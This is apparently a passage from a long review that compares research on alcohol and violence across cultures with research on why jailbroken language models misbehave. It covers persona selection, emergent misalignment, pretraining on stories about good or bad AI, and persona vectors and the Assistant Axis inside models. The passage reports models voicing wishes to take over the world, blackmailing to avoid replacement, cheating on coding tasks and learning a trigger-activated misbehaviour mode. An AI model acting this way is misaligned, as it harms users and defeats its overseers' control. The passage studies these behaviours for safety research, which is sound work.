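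The same calculation for Greece gave 0.16, which suggests that drinking had almost no effect on whether Greek pupils fought. The two "effect" columns in the table give regional averages of this score. The effect of getting drunk also varied between regions, so northern pupils' more frequent drunkenness does not fully explain the difference.

The method depends on pupils correctly judging why they fought. Kuendig, Plant and colleagues warn in *Alcohol-related adverse consequences* that studies often neglect cultural differences in what people attribute to alcohol. If Finns blame drink for a fight that Greeks would blame on an insult, the Finnish score will be too high. Felson and colleagues therefore ran a second analysis that ignored the pupils' explanations. The link between getting drunk more often and fighting was still stronger in the Nordic countries and Eastern Europe than in the Mediterranean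 countries, but the differences were modest. Each step up in how often pupils got drunk multiplied the odds of fighting by a factor about 11 percent larger in the Nordic countries, and 20 percent larger in Eastern Europe, than in the Mediterranean countries.

Northern pupils were no more convinced than southern ones that alcohol leads to violence, although they should have been the most convinced if belief caused these differences. The belief was most common in Turkey, where alcohol had the smallest effect, and least common in Eastern Europe, where it had one of the largest.

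Other researchers had already encountered the same problem. In 1994, Ralf Lindman and Alan Lang, who had done much to promote the role of belief, compared beliefs about alcohol and aggression across cultures. Room called in 2001 for more comparisons of what people expect from intoxication, and he and Sandra Bullock published one the following year. According to Felson and colleagues, Room and Bullock found no support for the idea that expectancies explain why alcohol and violence are more closely linked in northern Europe.

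This is a serious problem for a script account based on the belief that alcohol causes violence. It's less serious for one based on excuses, because a Greek and a Finn could agree that drink leads to violence but disagree about whether to forgive it. The survey also asked about violent crime in general, not about what pupils expected of themselves, but nobody has shown that a better question would reveal a difference between countries.

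Where and with whom teenagers drink seems a more promising explanation. Among pupils who drank heavily on their last drinking occasion, 69.5 percent of Nordic pupils did so at someone else's home, compared with 19.0 percent of Mediterranean pupils. Most Mediterranean pupils (75.3 percent) drank in bars, clubs and restaurants, compared with 21.7 percent of Nordic pupils. Felson and colleagues suggest that the Nordic pupils had no adults around and were with other drunk teenagers, who are more likely to encourage a fight than to stop one. They could not test this directly because the questions about places and fights covered different periods.

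Levinson describes an evening out that shows how hard it is to separate the effect of the place from the effect of the amount drunk. The ethnographer Burns went drinking with four young men from Charlestown, in Boston. They were quiet and respectful in a neighbourhood bar where older residents drank. They then went to an adult entertainment district, where they got into an argument, a fight involving a gun, and trouble with the police. The men apparently knew where they could get away with being rowdy, but by the end of the night each had also drunk at least a dozen beers.

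Migration can change both the rules and the amount people drink. Gordon found that Dominican men who immigrated to the northeastern United States gave up the hard drinking and fighting that had proved their masculinity at home, and took pride in work and family instead. Guatemalan men, who had mostly come without their families, kept the old ideal, and a third of them drank heavily. This is good evidence that circumstances can change how men drink within a few years, but weaker evidence about how they behave at a given level of drunkenness, because the Dominicans were also drinking less.

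### Newer comparisons

Treiber and Svensson compared 704 teenagers in Peterborough, England, with 514 in Malmö, Sweden. In the past year, 22.9 percent of the English group had hit or beaten someone up, compared with 7.6 percent of the Swedish group, and 35.5 percent had been drunk more than ten times, compared with 10.9 percent. The two groups had about the same self-control. Frequent drunkenness was most strongly associated with violence among teenagers with poor self-control, as one would expect if alcohol weakens self-control further.

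The gap in violence between the cities was about 15 percentage points before adjustment. After Treiber and Svensson adjusted for drinking, self-control, moral attitudes, and time spent with friends who got into trouble, the gap shrank to about 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. They found no difference between the countries in how drunkenness and self-control were related to violence, and concluded that the same process operates in both.

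Culture may still have made a difference. One of the moral attitudes was whether it is wrong to hit someone for a rude comment, which is the kind of rule that societies teach, so the adjustment removed part of what an anthropologist would call culture. The results suggest that the English teenagers had different rules and friends when they drank, rather than that alcohol affected them differently. But only about 39 of the Malmö teenagers had been violent, too few to rule out a moderate difference, and the survey did not record whether anyone was drunk at the time.

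*Country-Level Heavy Episodic Drinking and Individual-Level Experiences of Harm*, by Sundin, Landberg and colleagues, including Room, examined people's experiences of harm from others' drinking in 19 European countries. For each extra percentage point of the population who drank heavily at least once a month, the odds of suffering from someone else's drunken aggression were 5 percent higher for men and 6 percent higher for women. A ten-point difference corresponds to odds roughly 60 percent higher for men and 80 percent higher for women. Countries where people binge more may differ in other ways too, but this is what one would expect if large doses matter.

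A broader study by Kilian and colleagues used 50 reports on nearly 830,000 people in 61 countries. They estimated that about 17 percent of adults in high-income countries experienced insults, threats or other emotional violence because of other people's drinking in a year, compared with 28 percent in Central and Eastern Europe and Central Asia. Physical violence because of others' drinking affected around 3 percent of women and 5 percent of men in both regions. These regional averages can hide differences between countries, since the high-income region includes both Finland and Greece. Only one report came from sub-Saharan Africa and none came from the Middle East or North Africa, so large-scale surveys still provide little evidence about many of the societies that interested MacAndrew and Edgerton.

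### Two claims about culture

Arguments about *Drunken Comportment* often confuse the claim that culture shapes what drunk people do with the stronger claim that alcohol contributes nothing to their conduct apart from making them clumsy and changing how they feel. Room's introduction to the 1983 volume came close to the stronger claim when he described growing evidence that the link between alcohol and disinhibition was "a matter of cultural belief rather than of pharmacological action". A few lines later he wrote, more cautiously, that culture and circumstance "largely" determine how people act on the feelings alcohol gives them.

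The weaker claim is well supported. Schaefer's sample suggests that peaceful drunkenness is fairly common, and the European surveys, which asked the same questions everywhere, found that drunkenness and violence are more closely linked in some countries than in others. Problem deflation could explain some of the peaceful villages ethnographers described, but not differences between countries in pupils' anonymous answers. But the surveys suggest that culture shapes drunken behaviour less through what people believe alcohol does than through how much they drink, where, with whom, and what they think justifies hitting someone.

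MacAndrew and Edgerton's cases can't establish the stronger claim, that alcohol contributes nothing to drunken violence. They show that alcohol alone isn't enough to make people violent, but it could still make violence more likely, as a wet road makes a crash more likely. If alcohol mainly makes it harder to hold back after a provocation, a society where drinkers are seldom provoked will have little drunken violence, even though the drug affects them like anyone else. Fagan was right that there was only limited evidence of a direct pharmacological cause, but an indirect one would be enough to refute the stronger claim.

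There is some evidence of such a contribution even in southern Europe. *Alcohol and Violence in the Emergency Room* cites estimates from 1950 to 1995 that each extra litre of alcohol per person was associated with a rise in violence of 5.5 percent in the south, 8.5 percent in the centre and 12.4 percent in the north. Changes over time can have other causes, but the pattern suggests that culture alters the size of alcohol's effect without removing it. The pooled experiments also support this, and *Neurobiology of Aggression* reports laboratory studies in which aggression rose steadily with dose in both men and women.

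The Greek result is probably the best support for the stronger claim in these surveys. Felson and colleagues estimated an effect close to zero for both drinking (0.16) and getting drunk (0.22). But only 16 percent of the Greek pupils, or roughly 300, had been drunk in the past month. If they were mostly in restaurants with adults nearby, their good behaviour may show the effect of supervision rather than the effect of alcohol.

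## Whether jailbroken models act out what they have read about AI

Researchers choose the text a language model learns from, so they can test whether models behave badly because they have read that AI systems behave badly. Training models on different text resembles the first half of an experiment that nobody can run on people, which would involve raising two similar populations on different beliefs about alcohol and then getting both drunk.

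### What a jailbreak might release or cue

Most jailbroken models just supply what the user asked for. This shows that safety training had not removed the information, but it doesn't show that the model had a drive to share it. The disinhibition and script accounts differ more clearly when a model goes beyond the request, for example by threatening the user or announcing a plan to take over the world.

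According to the disinhibition account, a jailbreak releases drives that safety training had only suppressed, such as a tendency to seek power or avoid being shut down. This differs from the script account only if the drives come from something other than imitation. The most likely source is reinforcement learning, which might teach a model to pursue high scores whatever character it is playing.

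According to the script account, a jailbreak prompts the model to play a role it learned from novels, forum arguments and news stories about AI systems that escape control. When an input suggests that the usual rules no longer apply, the model produces what such a system would plausibly say next. If this is right, a model trained on different text would misbehave differently, or perhaps not at all.

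Shetty and colleagues reported in January 2026 that models made to write like drunk people became less careful about harm and privacy. Since alcohol can't be the cause, the models could have been acting on a learned idea of drunkenness. But the odd style might also have taken them outside the conversations their safety training covered, an explanation closer to the impairment account.

The disinhibition and script accounts can also both be partly true. A model might learn to play a villain from fiction, and post-training might suppress that role until a jailbreak removes the suppression. The jailbreak would then release a learned role rather than a drive. The difference still matters for choosing a remedy, since changing the training text should weaken a script but not a drive that came from rewards.

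### The persona selection model

The most developed version of the script account is the persona selection model. Marks and colleagues state it in four steps:

1. Pretraining teaches the model a range of characters, with some more probable than others. This includes guesses about what the "Assistant" in a dialogue is like. It might be helpful, rude or manipulative.
2. Post-training works like evidence. Each example of a good reply makes characters who would have given that reply more probable, and other characters less so.
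3. The result is still a range of possible Assistants, and the conversation so far narrows it further.
4. To predict what the AI will do, ask what the Assistant would do, as the model portrays it.

Jailbreaks occur at the third step. Marks and colleagues explain that some of them work by giving the model overwhelming evidence that the Assistant in the current conversation complies with every request.

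They credit the general idea to earlier writers, including Jacob Andreas and the pseudonymous janus, who both described language models in 2022 as simulators of the people behind a text, and Murray Shanahan and colleagues, who described chatbots as role-playing in 2023.

The second step follows the form of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

$$P(\text{character} \mid \text{reply}) \propto P(\text{reply} \mid \text{character}) \times P(\text{character})$$

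Suppose that a model starts out treating the Assistant as almost certainly a careful programmer, and that its developers then train it on replies containing code with a security hole. With invented numbers, the update looks like this:

| | Careful | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Chance that this character writes the insecure code | 1% | 20% | 50% |
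| Probability after one example | 28% | 56% | 16% |
| Probability after three examples | under 1% | 37% | 63% |

Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to insert security holes into code, and it began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world, although the new training mentioned neither. The training did not have this effect when the user messages in it explicitly asked for insecure code. The persona selection model easily explains the difference, because writing insecure code on request is not a sign of malice. Marks and colleagues compare training on such requests to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which doesn't teach the child to bully.

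Two other results are harder to explain without supposing that models take on characters. A model trained to use archaic names for birds also answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, and said that the United States had 38 states. Another model, trained to respond like the good Terminator of the second film, behaved like the murderous one of the first when told that the year was 1984, when that film is set. Its training had included only the good Terminator's behaviour, so the murderous behaviour must have come from what it had already learned about the films.

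Marks and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a sentence about its secret goal, and the model completed it with making paperclips. A machine that destroys the world to make paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI risk, and it is hard to imagine how Anthropic's training could have rewarded an interest in paperclips. This is probably the clearest case of a model reciting a script about AI. But a prompt that mentions a secret goal makes the model likely to name one, so the completion is weak evidence of what the model would do unprompted.

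### Could the theory have explained the opposite result?

A commenter on the online version of the post objected that most insecure code comes from well-meaning people who don't know much about security. If the model had stayed friendly after the training, supporters of the theory could have said it had learned to play a careless programmer. The commenter wanted them to make predictions in advance.

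The reply in the post's defence was that the training examples don't look like ordinary carelessness. The model fills in only a few lines of code each time, and those lines always contain a security hole, often one with no apparent purpose. The relevant comparison is also with the same model before the training, so the claim is only that malice became more common.

With the invented numbers above, malice overtakes carelessness only because the malicious character is more likely to write such code (50 percent against 20). If the two figures were swapped, each new example would make carelessness more probable relative to malice. The theory therefore predicts the result only for someone who has already judged what the examples imply about their author. The script account of drunkenness has a similar weakness when researchers choose the script after seeing the behaviour. The commenter conceded,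 however, that the bird names were harder to explain away.

### Whether anything lies behind the persona

Marks and colleagues describe a range of views about whether the model has goals of its own, and they don't claim that the Assistant explains everything an AI does.

The "masked shoggoth" view, named after a tentacled monster from horror fiction, is at one extreme. It holds that the model is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and could drop the act. This is a strong form of the disinhibition account. The view at the other extreme is that the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant as a program and has no goals of its own.

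An intermediate possibility is that post-training creates a simple mechanism that switches between characters. If developers trained a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to play a character who lies, or it could learn to switch to one whose knowledge stops in 2020. In the second case, the system would deceive the user even though the character isn't lying.

Marks and colleagues offer mixed evidence on this question. Outside the chat format, trained models mostly continue documents as base models do, with no sign of a hidden agent. But in one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a *user's* message about a coin toss. If the coin landed heads, the AI would solve a problem about dice, and if it landed tails, the AI would help poison a city's water supply. The model wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across many versions of the test, its base model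 typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

People who hold the shoggoth view can explain such observations as the model's own preferences, while those who hold the operating system view can explain them as the Assistant's traits carrying over to other characters. Marks and colleagues think the observations don't give much evidence either way.

They have two reasons to expect the Assistant character to explain most of a model's behaviour. Post-training may add little that is fundamentally new, and a model can easily satisfy that training by reusing a character it can already play. Either reason could stop holding. Programs have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning alone, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't require copying human characters.

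One commenter argued that heavy reinforcement learning will gradually distort the Assistant until the distinction between character and model breaks down. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that the theory makes some successful predictions but calls it an incomplete model of how AI behaves now and will behave in future. *LLM assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent* (2026) gives the impression that newer assistants are more capable than older ones but have less coherent personalities. Marks and colleagues, also going by impression, had not noticed the theory becoming a worse guide during 2025, when developers greatly increased post-training.

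### Models raised on different text about AI

The script account predicts that changing what a model reads about AI will change how it behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training models that differed only in what they read about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (weights), which is small by current standards. Each processed about 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), then another 50 billion from higher-quality text in a stage called midtraining.

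The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text, including what people had written about AI. For a second, they filtered out most discussion of AI, replacing about 9 percent of the documents. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus extra documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems faced a high-stakes choice. The AI systems chose badly in one model's extra documents and well in the other's. Other language models wrote these documents in forms such as news articles, research papers and science fiction.

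The test had 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two actions to choose from. In one scenario, the AI is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. The misalignment score is the percentage of questions on which the model picks the action that goes against what people want from it. Small models often pick whichever option comes first, so Tice and colleagues averaged the results over eight versions of each question, which included both orders of the options.

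The extra documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook, and the researchers wrote no documents for them. They also trained versions of the model with the extra documents added only in a short final stage.

| Text about AI | Questions with matching documents | Questions without | Questions with matching documents, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
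| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad AI added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Bad AI added at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Good AI added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Good AI added at the end | 1% | 1% | 9% |

The fall from 45 to 9 percent is the main result. Scores also fell on the questions without matching documents, so the model had not just memorised answers.

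The evidence that bad examples make models worse is harder to interpret. A model that answered at random would score 50 percent. The ordinary model's 45 percent is close to that, and the rise to 51 percent could mean only that the model had no preference. The 74 percent score is much better evidence because it is well above what guessing would produce.

All the models then had the same post-training, which included examples of safe behaviour. For the last column, Tice and colleagues also told each model that it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The gap between the ordinary model and the one trained on text about good AI shrank from about 36 points to 24, so roughly two-thirds of it remained. Without that instruction, the two models scored 35 and 13 percent.

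One result doesn't fit a simple script account. The model that had read about bad AI throughout its training ended up at 21 percent, better than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. That is possible, but they trained only one model of each kind, so some of the differences may be due to chance variation between training runs.

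An earlier version of *Alignment Pretraining* reported that further training on harmless material weakened the effects of post-training, and the models moved back towards their scores from before it. This looks like disinhibition, except that the tendency that returned came partly from what the models had read. The result gives some support to the idea that post-training can hold back a learned script.

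The experiment can't show whether stories about evil robots or factual discussion of AI raised the ordinary model's score, because the filter removed both. Tice and colleagues also added stories about admirable AI, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. These worked much less well than the documents about high-stakes choices. The researchers acknowledge that those documents may have worked mainly because they resembled the test.

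### Where the comparison with drinking cultures stops

Tice and colleagues changed what a model learned about AI from the beginning and kept nearly everything else the same. Alcohol researchers would have liked to run a similar experiment on beliefs about drink. Briddell and Wilson tried to change men's beliefs with a few sentences and failed. Levine could compare Americans before and after the temperance movement, but much else about the country had also changed.

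None of the models in the experiment were jailbroken, so it shows that training text about AI affects a model's ordinary answers, but not that it affects how a model behaves when jailbroken. A direct test would apply the same jailbreaks to all the models. If jailbroken models follow a script learned from that text, the model trained on text about good AI should misbehave less. If jailbreaks release drives that don't depend on the text, the models should misbehave about equally.

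The documents were also about how AI systems behave in general. Teaching a model that AI systems behave badly in one particular state would be a closer parallel to teaching people that drink makes men violent. Young describes such an experiment on Nemotron 120B, a much larger model. The documents in that experiment described AI systems that behaved well except in a special mode, where they could misbehave. A newly invented marker switched the mode on. The model learned to misbehave only in that mode.

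This closely resembles a time out, and the marker is a purer placebo than flat tonic in a vodka bottle, because it had no meaning or effect until the documents gave it one. The experiment shows that a model can learn a script for a special state from descriptions alone, but not whether existing models have learned one for being jailbroken.

The comparison also fails because alcohol slows people's reactions even if they have no beliefs about it, whereas a jailbreak is only more text. Unless that text works by disrupting the computation, it can affect the model only through what the model has learned.

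### Larger models and harder tests

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a partial replication on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on Tice's documents about good AI, one on the documents about bad AI, and one on neither. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code, but left out safety training because it might hide the effect.

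On Tice's own questions, the three models came out in the expected order, though closer together. In more realistic conversations, neither the good-AI model nor the bad-AI model was consistently better, and both did as well as or better than the model that had read neither set. The good-AI model did better in a test of whether it would blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, but the bad-AI model did better in a test of concern for people's long-term welfare. When the models had to carry out tasks, such as coding problems they could pass only by cheating, their average scores were about the same.

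This is a serious problem for the claim that models simply become what they read about. OpenAI suggests the documents may have made questions of good and bad behaviour more prominent to the model, whether the AI in them behaved well or badly. The replication was not exact. It added the documents only after pretraining and used about 340 million tokens of them, compared with more than 5 billion in Tice's main experiment. But Tice's late additions were similar in size and had large effects on the multiple-choice questions, so the amount of text probably isn't the whole explanation.

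A model may also learn a script for bad behaviour from stories with no AI in them. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes training GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, a helpful character is insulted and starts to give subtly harmful advice while staying friendly. Afterwards the model gave harmful advice in 16 percent of conversations where the user became rude, and in none where the user stayed polite. A version trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9 percent of the rude conversations.

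In other experiments, the model picked up habits more readily from characters who resembled it, such as helpful people, than from dismissive ones. *Story Imprinting* notes that this may conflict with the persona selection model, since a story about a human is not obviously evidence about an AI assistant. The conflict looks fairly mild, because Marks and colleagues also think the Assistant draws on human characters. The finding is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to remove the script by removing stories about evil robots, because fiction also has many decent people who turn nasty when provoked.

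In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how robust the effects of such documents are, using models of up to 110 billion parameters. The model's task was to choose a crew for a trading voyage. One version was first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both were then trained on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice.

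When the researchers made the motives conflict, the first version followed the charter 90 percent of the time. After they repeated its training with 164 of the examples (2 percent) replaced by ones that favoured profit over the charter, it did so only 13 percent of the time. Making the opposite replacement in the other version's training cut its preference for profit from 92 to 46 percent. If the same holds for what models read about AI as for shipping rules, that reading matters most where later training leaves the choice open.

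In conversation, the two models that had read about the charter gave similarly accurate answers about its rules and endorsed it about equally, although one of them usually didn't follow it when choosing a crew. In a further experiment with reinforcement learning, a model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its written reasoning and then chose the profitable crew anyway.

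## What measurements inside models show about personas

What models write about themselves can be a poor guide to what they do, as with the model that quoted its charter and then broke it. Researchers can also measure what happens inside a model as it writes. For each token, a language model computes numbers called activations, often thousands at each layer (stage) of the computation. If a jailbreak makes the model play a different character, these numbers should change in a recognisable way.

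### Finding a trait and strengthening it

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, adapted a method for finding traits that Runjin Chen and colleagues had developed. To find "evil", they describe a malicious character called Alex to the model and ask what Alex would do in various situations, such as finding a neighbour's wallet. Then they do the same with a harmless Alex. A second model grades the answers, and the researchers keep only coherent ones that express the intended trait. They average the activations for each set and subtract:

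$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{evil}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}$$

The result, v, is a direction. Suppose a model had only two activations, which averaged 4 and 1 during evil answers and 1 and 2 during harmless ones. The evil direction would then be (3, −1), meaning the first activation goes up and the second goes down a little.

This is only a correlation, and the direction might instead reflect another difference, since evil answers may also be shorter or ruder than harmless ones. To test whether the direction affects behaviour, researchers use steering, which means adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model answers ordinary questions. If adding it makes the answers crueller and subtracting it makes them kinder, the direction has a causal effect. Alcohol researchers do much the same when they give people alcohol instead of comparing people who are already drunk with sober people.

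A sparse autoencoder, a second and smaller network, can find directions without anyone naming a trait first. It learns to rebuild each set of activations by combining a few features from a large dictionary, and each feature has its own direction. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

### The comically evil feature

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used this method to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. The original example is the model that Betley and colleagues trained to write insecure code. Wang and colleagues got the same effect by training GPT-4o to give bad advice about health, law or car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested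 robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

They also repeated the training on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Before training on the bad advice, this version misbehaved in a few narrow areas but not generally. Afterwards it was about as misaligned as the ordinary version. If the bad advice had only removed a restraint from safety training, this version should have been broadly misaligned from the start. This counts against the disinhibition account, but not decisively, because this version had still learned to be a helpful assistant, and that may restrain a model too. When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a different model, the versions without safety training did become more misaligned than the others.

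To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, the researchers compared its activations on 44 questions that tend to bring out misbehaviour, before and after training. From a dictionary of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activation had risen most and steered the original model with each. They kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment.

Wang and colleagues called the strongest feature the "toxic persona" feature. It responds most to quotations from morally dubious characters, such as a conversation in which wartime airmen joke about the houses they shot at. When the researchers strengthened the feature, GPT-4o's answers resembled those of a comically evil character. For example, its response to being offered one wish was a request for unlimited control over everyone's lives. Weakening the feature in the misaligned models made them behave better. Several of the other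 nine features relate to sarcasm or fiction.

The style of these answers supports the script account, because a drive learned by chasing rewards would have no obvious reason to produce answers that sound like a pantomime villain. Wang and colleagues also found a reason why training on bad advice would strengthen this feature. Turning the feature up in the original model, without any training, made the bad-advice examples easier for the model to predict and almost all the good-advice examples harder. This is the kind of evidence about character that the persona selection model describes.

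*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four models whose weights are public. Strengthening one feature produced misaligned answers 62 percent of the time, compared with at most 35 percent after training on bad advice. Only a fifth of the features picked as likely causes caused misalignment when strengthened, but randomly chosen features almost never did, so the results are not a side effect of disturbing the model.

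Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for the text that most strongly activated the working features. They found recurring stories about villains and domination, the kind of text from which a model would learn the role if the script account is right. Further training on those documents did not reliably make a model misaligned, but training on questions and answers that another model had written from the same material did. The form of the training text therefore seems to matter as well as its subject.

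### Which jailbreaks call up a character

The toxic persona feature also responds to jailbreaks, especially those that ask the model to adopt a transgressive character. Wang and colleagues used another model to sort 15,000 jailbreak prompts by whether they described such a character, then measured the feature on those prompts and on 15,000 ordinary ones.

They use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the feature separates these groups. The AUROC is the probability that the feature is more active on a randomly chosen persona jailbreak than on a randomly chosen ordinary prompt, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

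| Persona jailbreaks compared with | AUROC | Equivalent d, if the activations follow bell curves |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 0.96 | 2.5 |
| Other jailbreaks | 0.93 | 2.1 |

These are very large differences, since a medium effect (d = 0.5) would give an AUROC of only 0.64.

The second row matters more here because the feature responds much less to jailbreaks that don't describe a character. If every jailbreak worked by calling up this villain, the feature should respond about equally to all of them. The script account may therefore be right only about jailbreaks that describe a character. An AUROC doesn't depend on how many prompts are in each group, so these figures don't show how common each kind of jailbreak is.

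Other jailbreaks may only weaken refusal. *HARC* (2026), a paper on defending models against jailbreaks, reports that in some layers the direction for recognising harm is nearly independent of the direction for refusing. It proposes that some jailbreaks suppress refusal whether or not the model has recognised the harm. This would fit the disinhibition account's claim that a restraint has been removed, but not its claim that the restraint was holding back an impulse.

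Even for persona jailbreaks, the AUROC doesn't establish that the change of character makes the jailbreak succeed. The feature might be active because the prompt describes a villain, whether or not the model goes on to play one. To test whether the change is the cause, researchers have to prevent it and see whether the jailbreak still works.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B ("B" means billions of parameters). They had each model play 275 roles, including an editor, a jester and a whale. For each role, the model answered 240 questions under five instructions, giving 1,200 answers. They averaged the activations for each role and looked for the direction along which these averages differed most.

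In all three models, that direction ran from characters such as the bard and the ghost to roles such as the reviewer and the consultant. The ordinary assistant lay almost at the consultant's end, but nearer the middle on the other main directions. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the difference between the ordinary assistant's average activations and those of all the other roles.

The models took on other identities more readily when steered away from the assistant persona. When told to act as a debugger, Qwen normally gave its own name, but after steering it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over ten years' experience. Strong steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

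Lu and colleagues then tested a set of persona jailbreaks. Depending on the model, these succeeded between 65 and 89 percent of the time, whereas the same harmful questions without a jailbreak got harmful answers at most 4.5 percent of the time. To hold a model near the assistant end, they used activation capping:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's current position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5, the formula moves a model at 3 up to 5 and leaves a model at 7 unchanged. Lu and colleagues set τ close to the ordinary assistant's average position and applied the cap in several neighbouring layers.

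With the best settings, harmful answers fell by nearly 60 percent in Qwen and Llama, with no overall loss on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, following instructions and emotional intelligence. This is good evidence that moving away from the assistant is part of how these jailbreaks work. It isn't the whole explanation, because roughly a quarter to a third of the jailbreaks would still succeed after a 60 percent cut. Lu and colleagues chose the settings after comparing many on these same measures, so the result may slightly overstate the benefit.

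Leaving the assistant's role seems to make bad behaviour possible without determining what the model will do. When Lu and colleagues gave a model a role and then asked it a harmful question, its answers tended to be more harmful the further it was from the assistant, but the role also mattered. Angels and demons were about equally far from the assistant, and the demons were more harmful. A defender of the disinhibition account could say that the assistant end of the axis is the restraint and that moving away from it lets out whatever was underneath, but then much the same behaviour should come out whatever the role.

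Models also drifted from the assistant persona without a jailbreak, during conversations about a user's emotional troubles or the nature of AI. They stayed close to it when helping with code. The user's latest message predicted well where a model's next answer would fall on the axis. The drinkers Westermeyer watched in Minnesota were a little similar, in that they changed their behaviour when an acquaintance walked in.

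### Directions that predate the assistant

The script account would be hard to defend if post-training had created the evil direction, perhaps by rewarding ruthless behaviour. Moskvoretskii and colleagues checked this on OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers published copies saved during pretraining. The researchers extracted directions for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour from 17 of these copies.

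Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining. They may have existed earlier, but the method can't find them until a model can write coherent text. Each trait developed at its own pace. Evil reached nearly its full strength early, while humour had barely emerged by the end, perhaps because being funny takes more skill.

Directions from these early copies still steered the finished assistant, although they changed considerably over the rest of pretraining. The finished model was harder to steer towards evil and sycophancy, mainly because of the post-training stage that teaches a model to prefer some answers to others. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining forms the personas and post-training only adjusts how strongly the model expresses them. A second model, Apertus-8B, gave broadly similar results, but directions for evil taken from most of its pretraining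 had almost no effect on the finished assistant.

The Assistant Axis seems to be partly inherited from pretraining too. When Lu and colleagues used it to steer base models, the models' text shifted towards helpful people such as therapists and consultants.

These findings suggest that the evil a jailbreak brings out could come from text alone, since the trait was present before any reinforcement learning. They are also consistent with a limited kind of disinhibition, because post-training does seem to suppress the trait. But a model needs some representation of malice to predict what a villain in a novel will do next, and having one doesn't make the model malicious.

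### Whether every role shares one set of preferences

The "masked shoggoth" view holds that a single agent lies beneath every character. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for signs of such an agent. They repeatedly offered Gemma 3 27B two tasks, such as a mathematics problem and a short story, and recorded which it chose. They used these choices to score each of 6,000 tasks by how much the model preferred it, then looked for a direction in the activations that predicted the scores.

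Gilg and colleagues found a direction that predicted preferences on new tasks well (a correlation of 0.87) and also affected choices. When they added it to the words describing one task and subtracted it from those describing the other, the model chose the first task about 99 percent of the time. Reversing the signs reduced this to about 1 percent.

They then instructed Gemma to be a sadist called Damien Kross. Along the same direction, harmful answers had scored 4.52 points below harmless ones for the ordinary assistant, but they scored 1.15 points above for Kross. The model apparently used some of the same machinery to represent what each character likes, even though the characters liked different things. Steering along the direction made Kross crueller but had no such effect on the assistant. In the other model they tested, Qwen 3.5 122B, the evil role narrowed the gap between harmful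 and harmless answers but did not reverse it.

If a single agent plays every character, traces of its own preferences should appear in each role. Gilg and colleagues trained a separate preference predictor on each of seven characters, including the assistant, and applied it to the others. Each predictor's results leaned towards the preferences of the character it was trained on. After adjusting for this, Gilg and colleagues found that the predictions leaned towards the assistant no more than towards several other characters, including a mathematician. They found no clear sign of preferences that stayed the same across every role.

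This is evidence against the shoggoth view, but its strength depends on what the shoggoth would want. The test might not detect an agent whose preferences differ from those of all seven characters. Most of the tasks were also things users ask for, and an agent that cared about power or survival might have no preference between writing a short story and solving an equation.

The result may not extend to characters trained into a model. Gilg and colleagues also trained Qwen to be a sadist, and the assistant's preference direction barely predicted the sadist's preferences (correlation −0.10), though smaller models with trained-in characters shared some of the assistant's direction. Characters created by instructions are the closer comparison for jailbreaks, since a jailbreak doesn't change the weights.

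Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, found something that several roles share, and it resembles the assistant. They had the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 play a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog. A feature that makes the assistant validate people's feelings was active in at least 99.5 percent of each role's replies. Features of this kind were nearly always inactive when the model wrote about characters in a story. This doesn't contradict Gilg and colleagues, since roles could share the assistant's manners without sharing its preferences. All four roles were harmless, so the experiment can't show how many of the assistant's features stay active when the model plays a villain.

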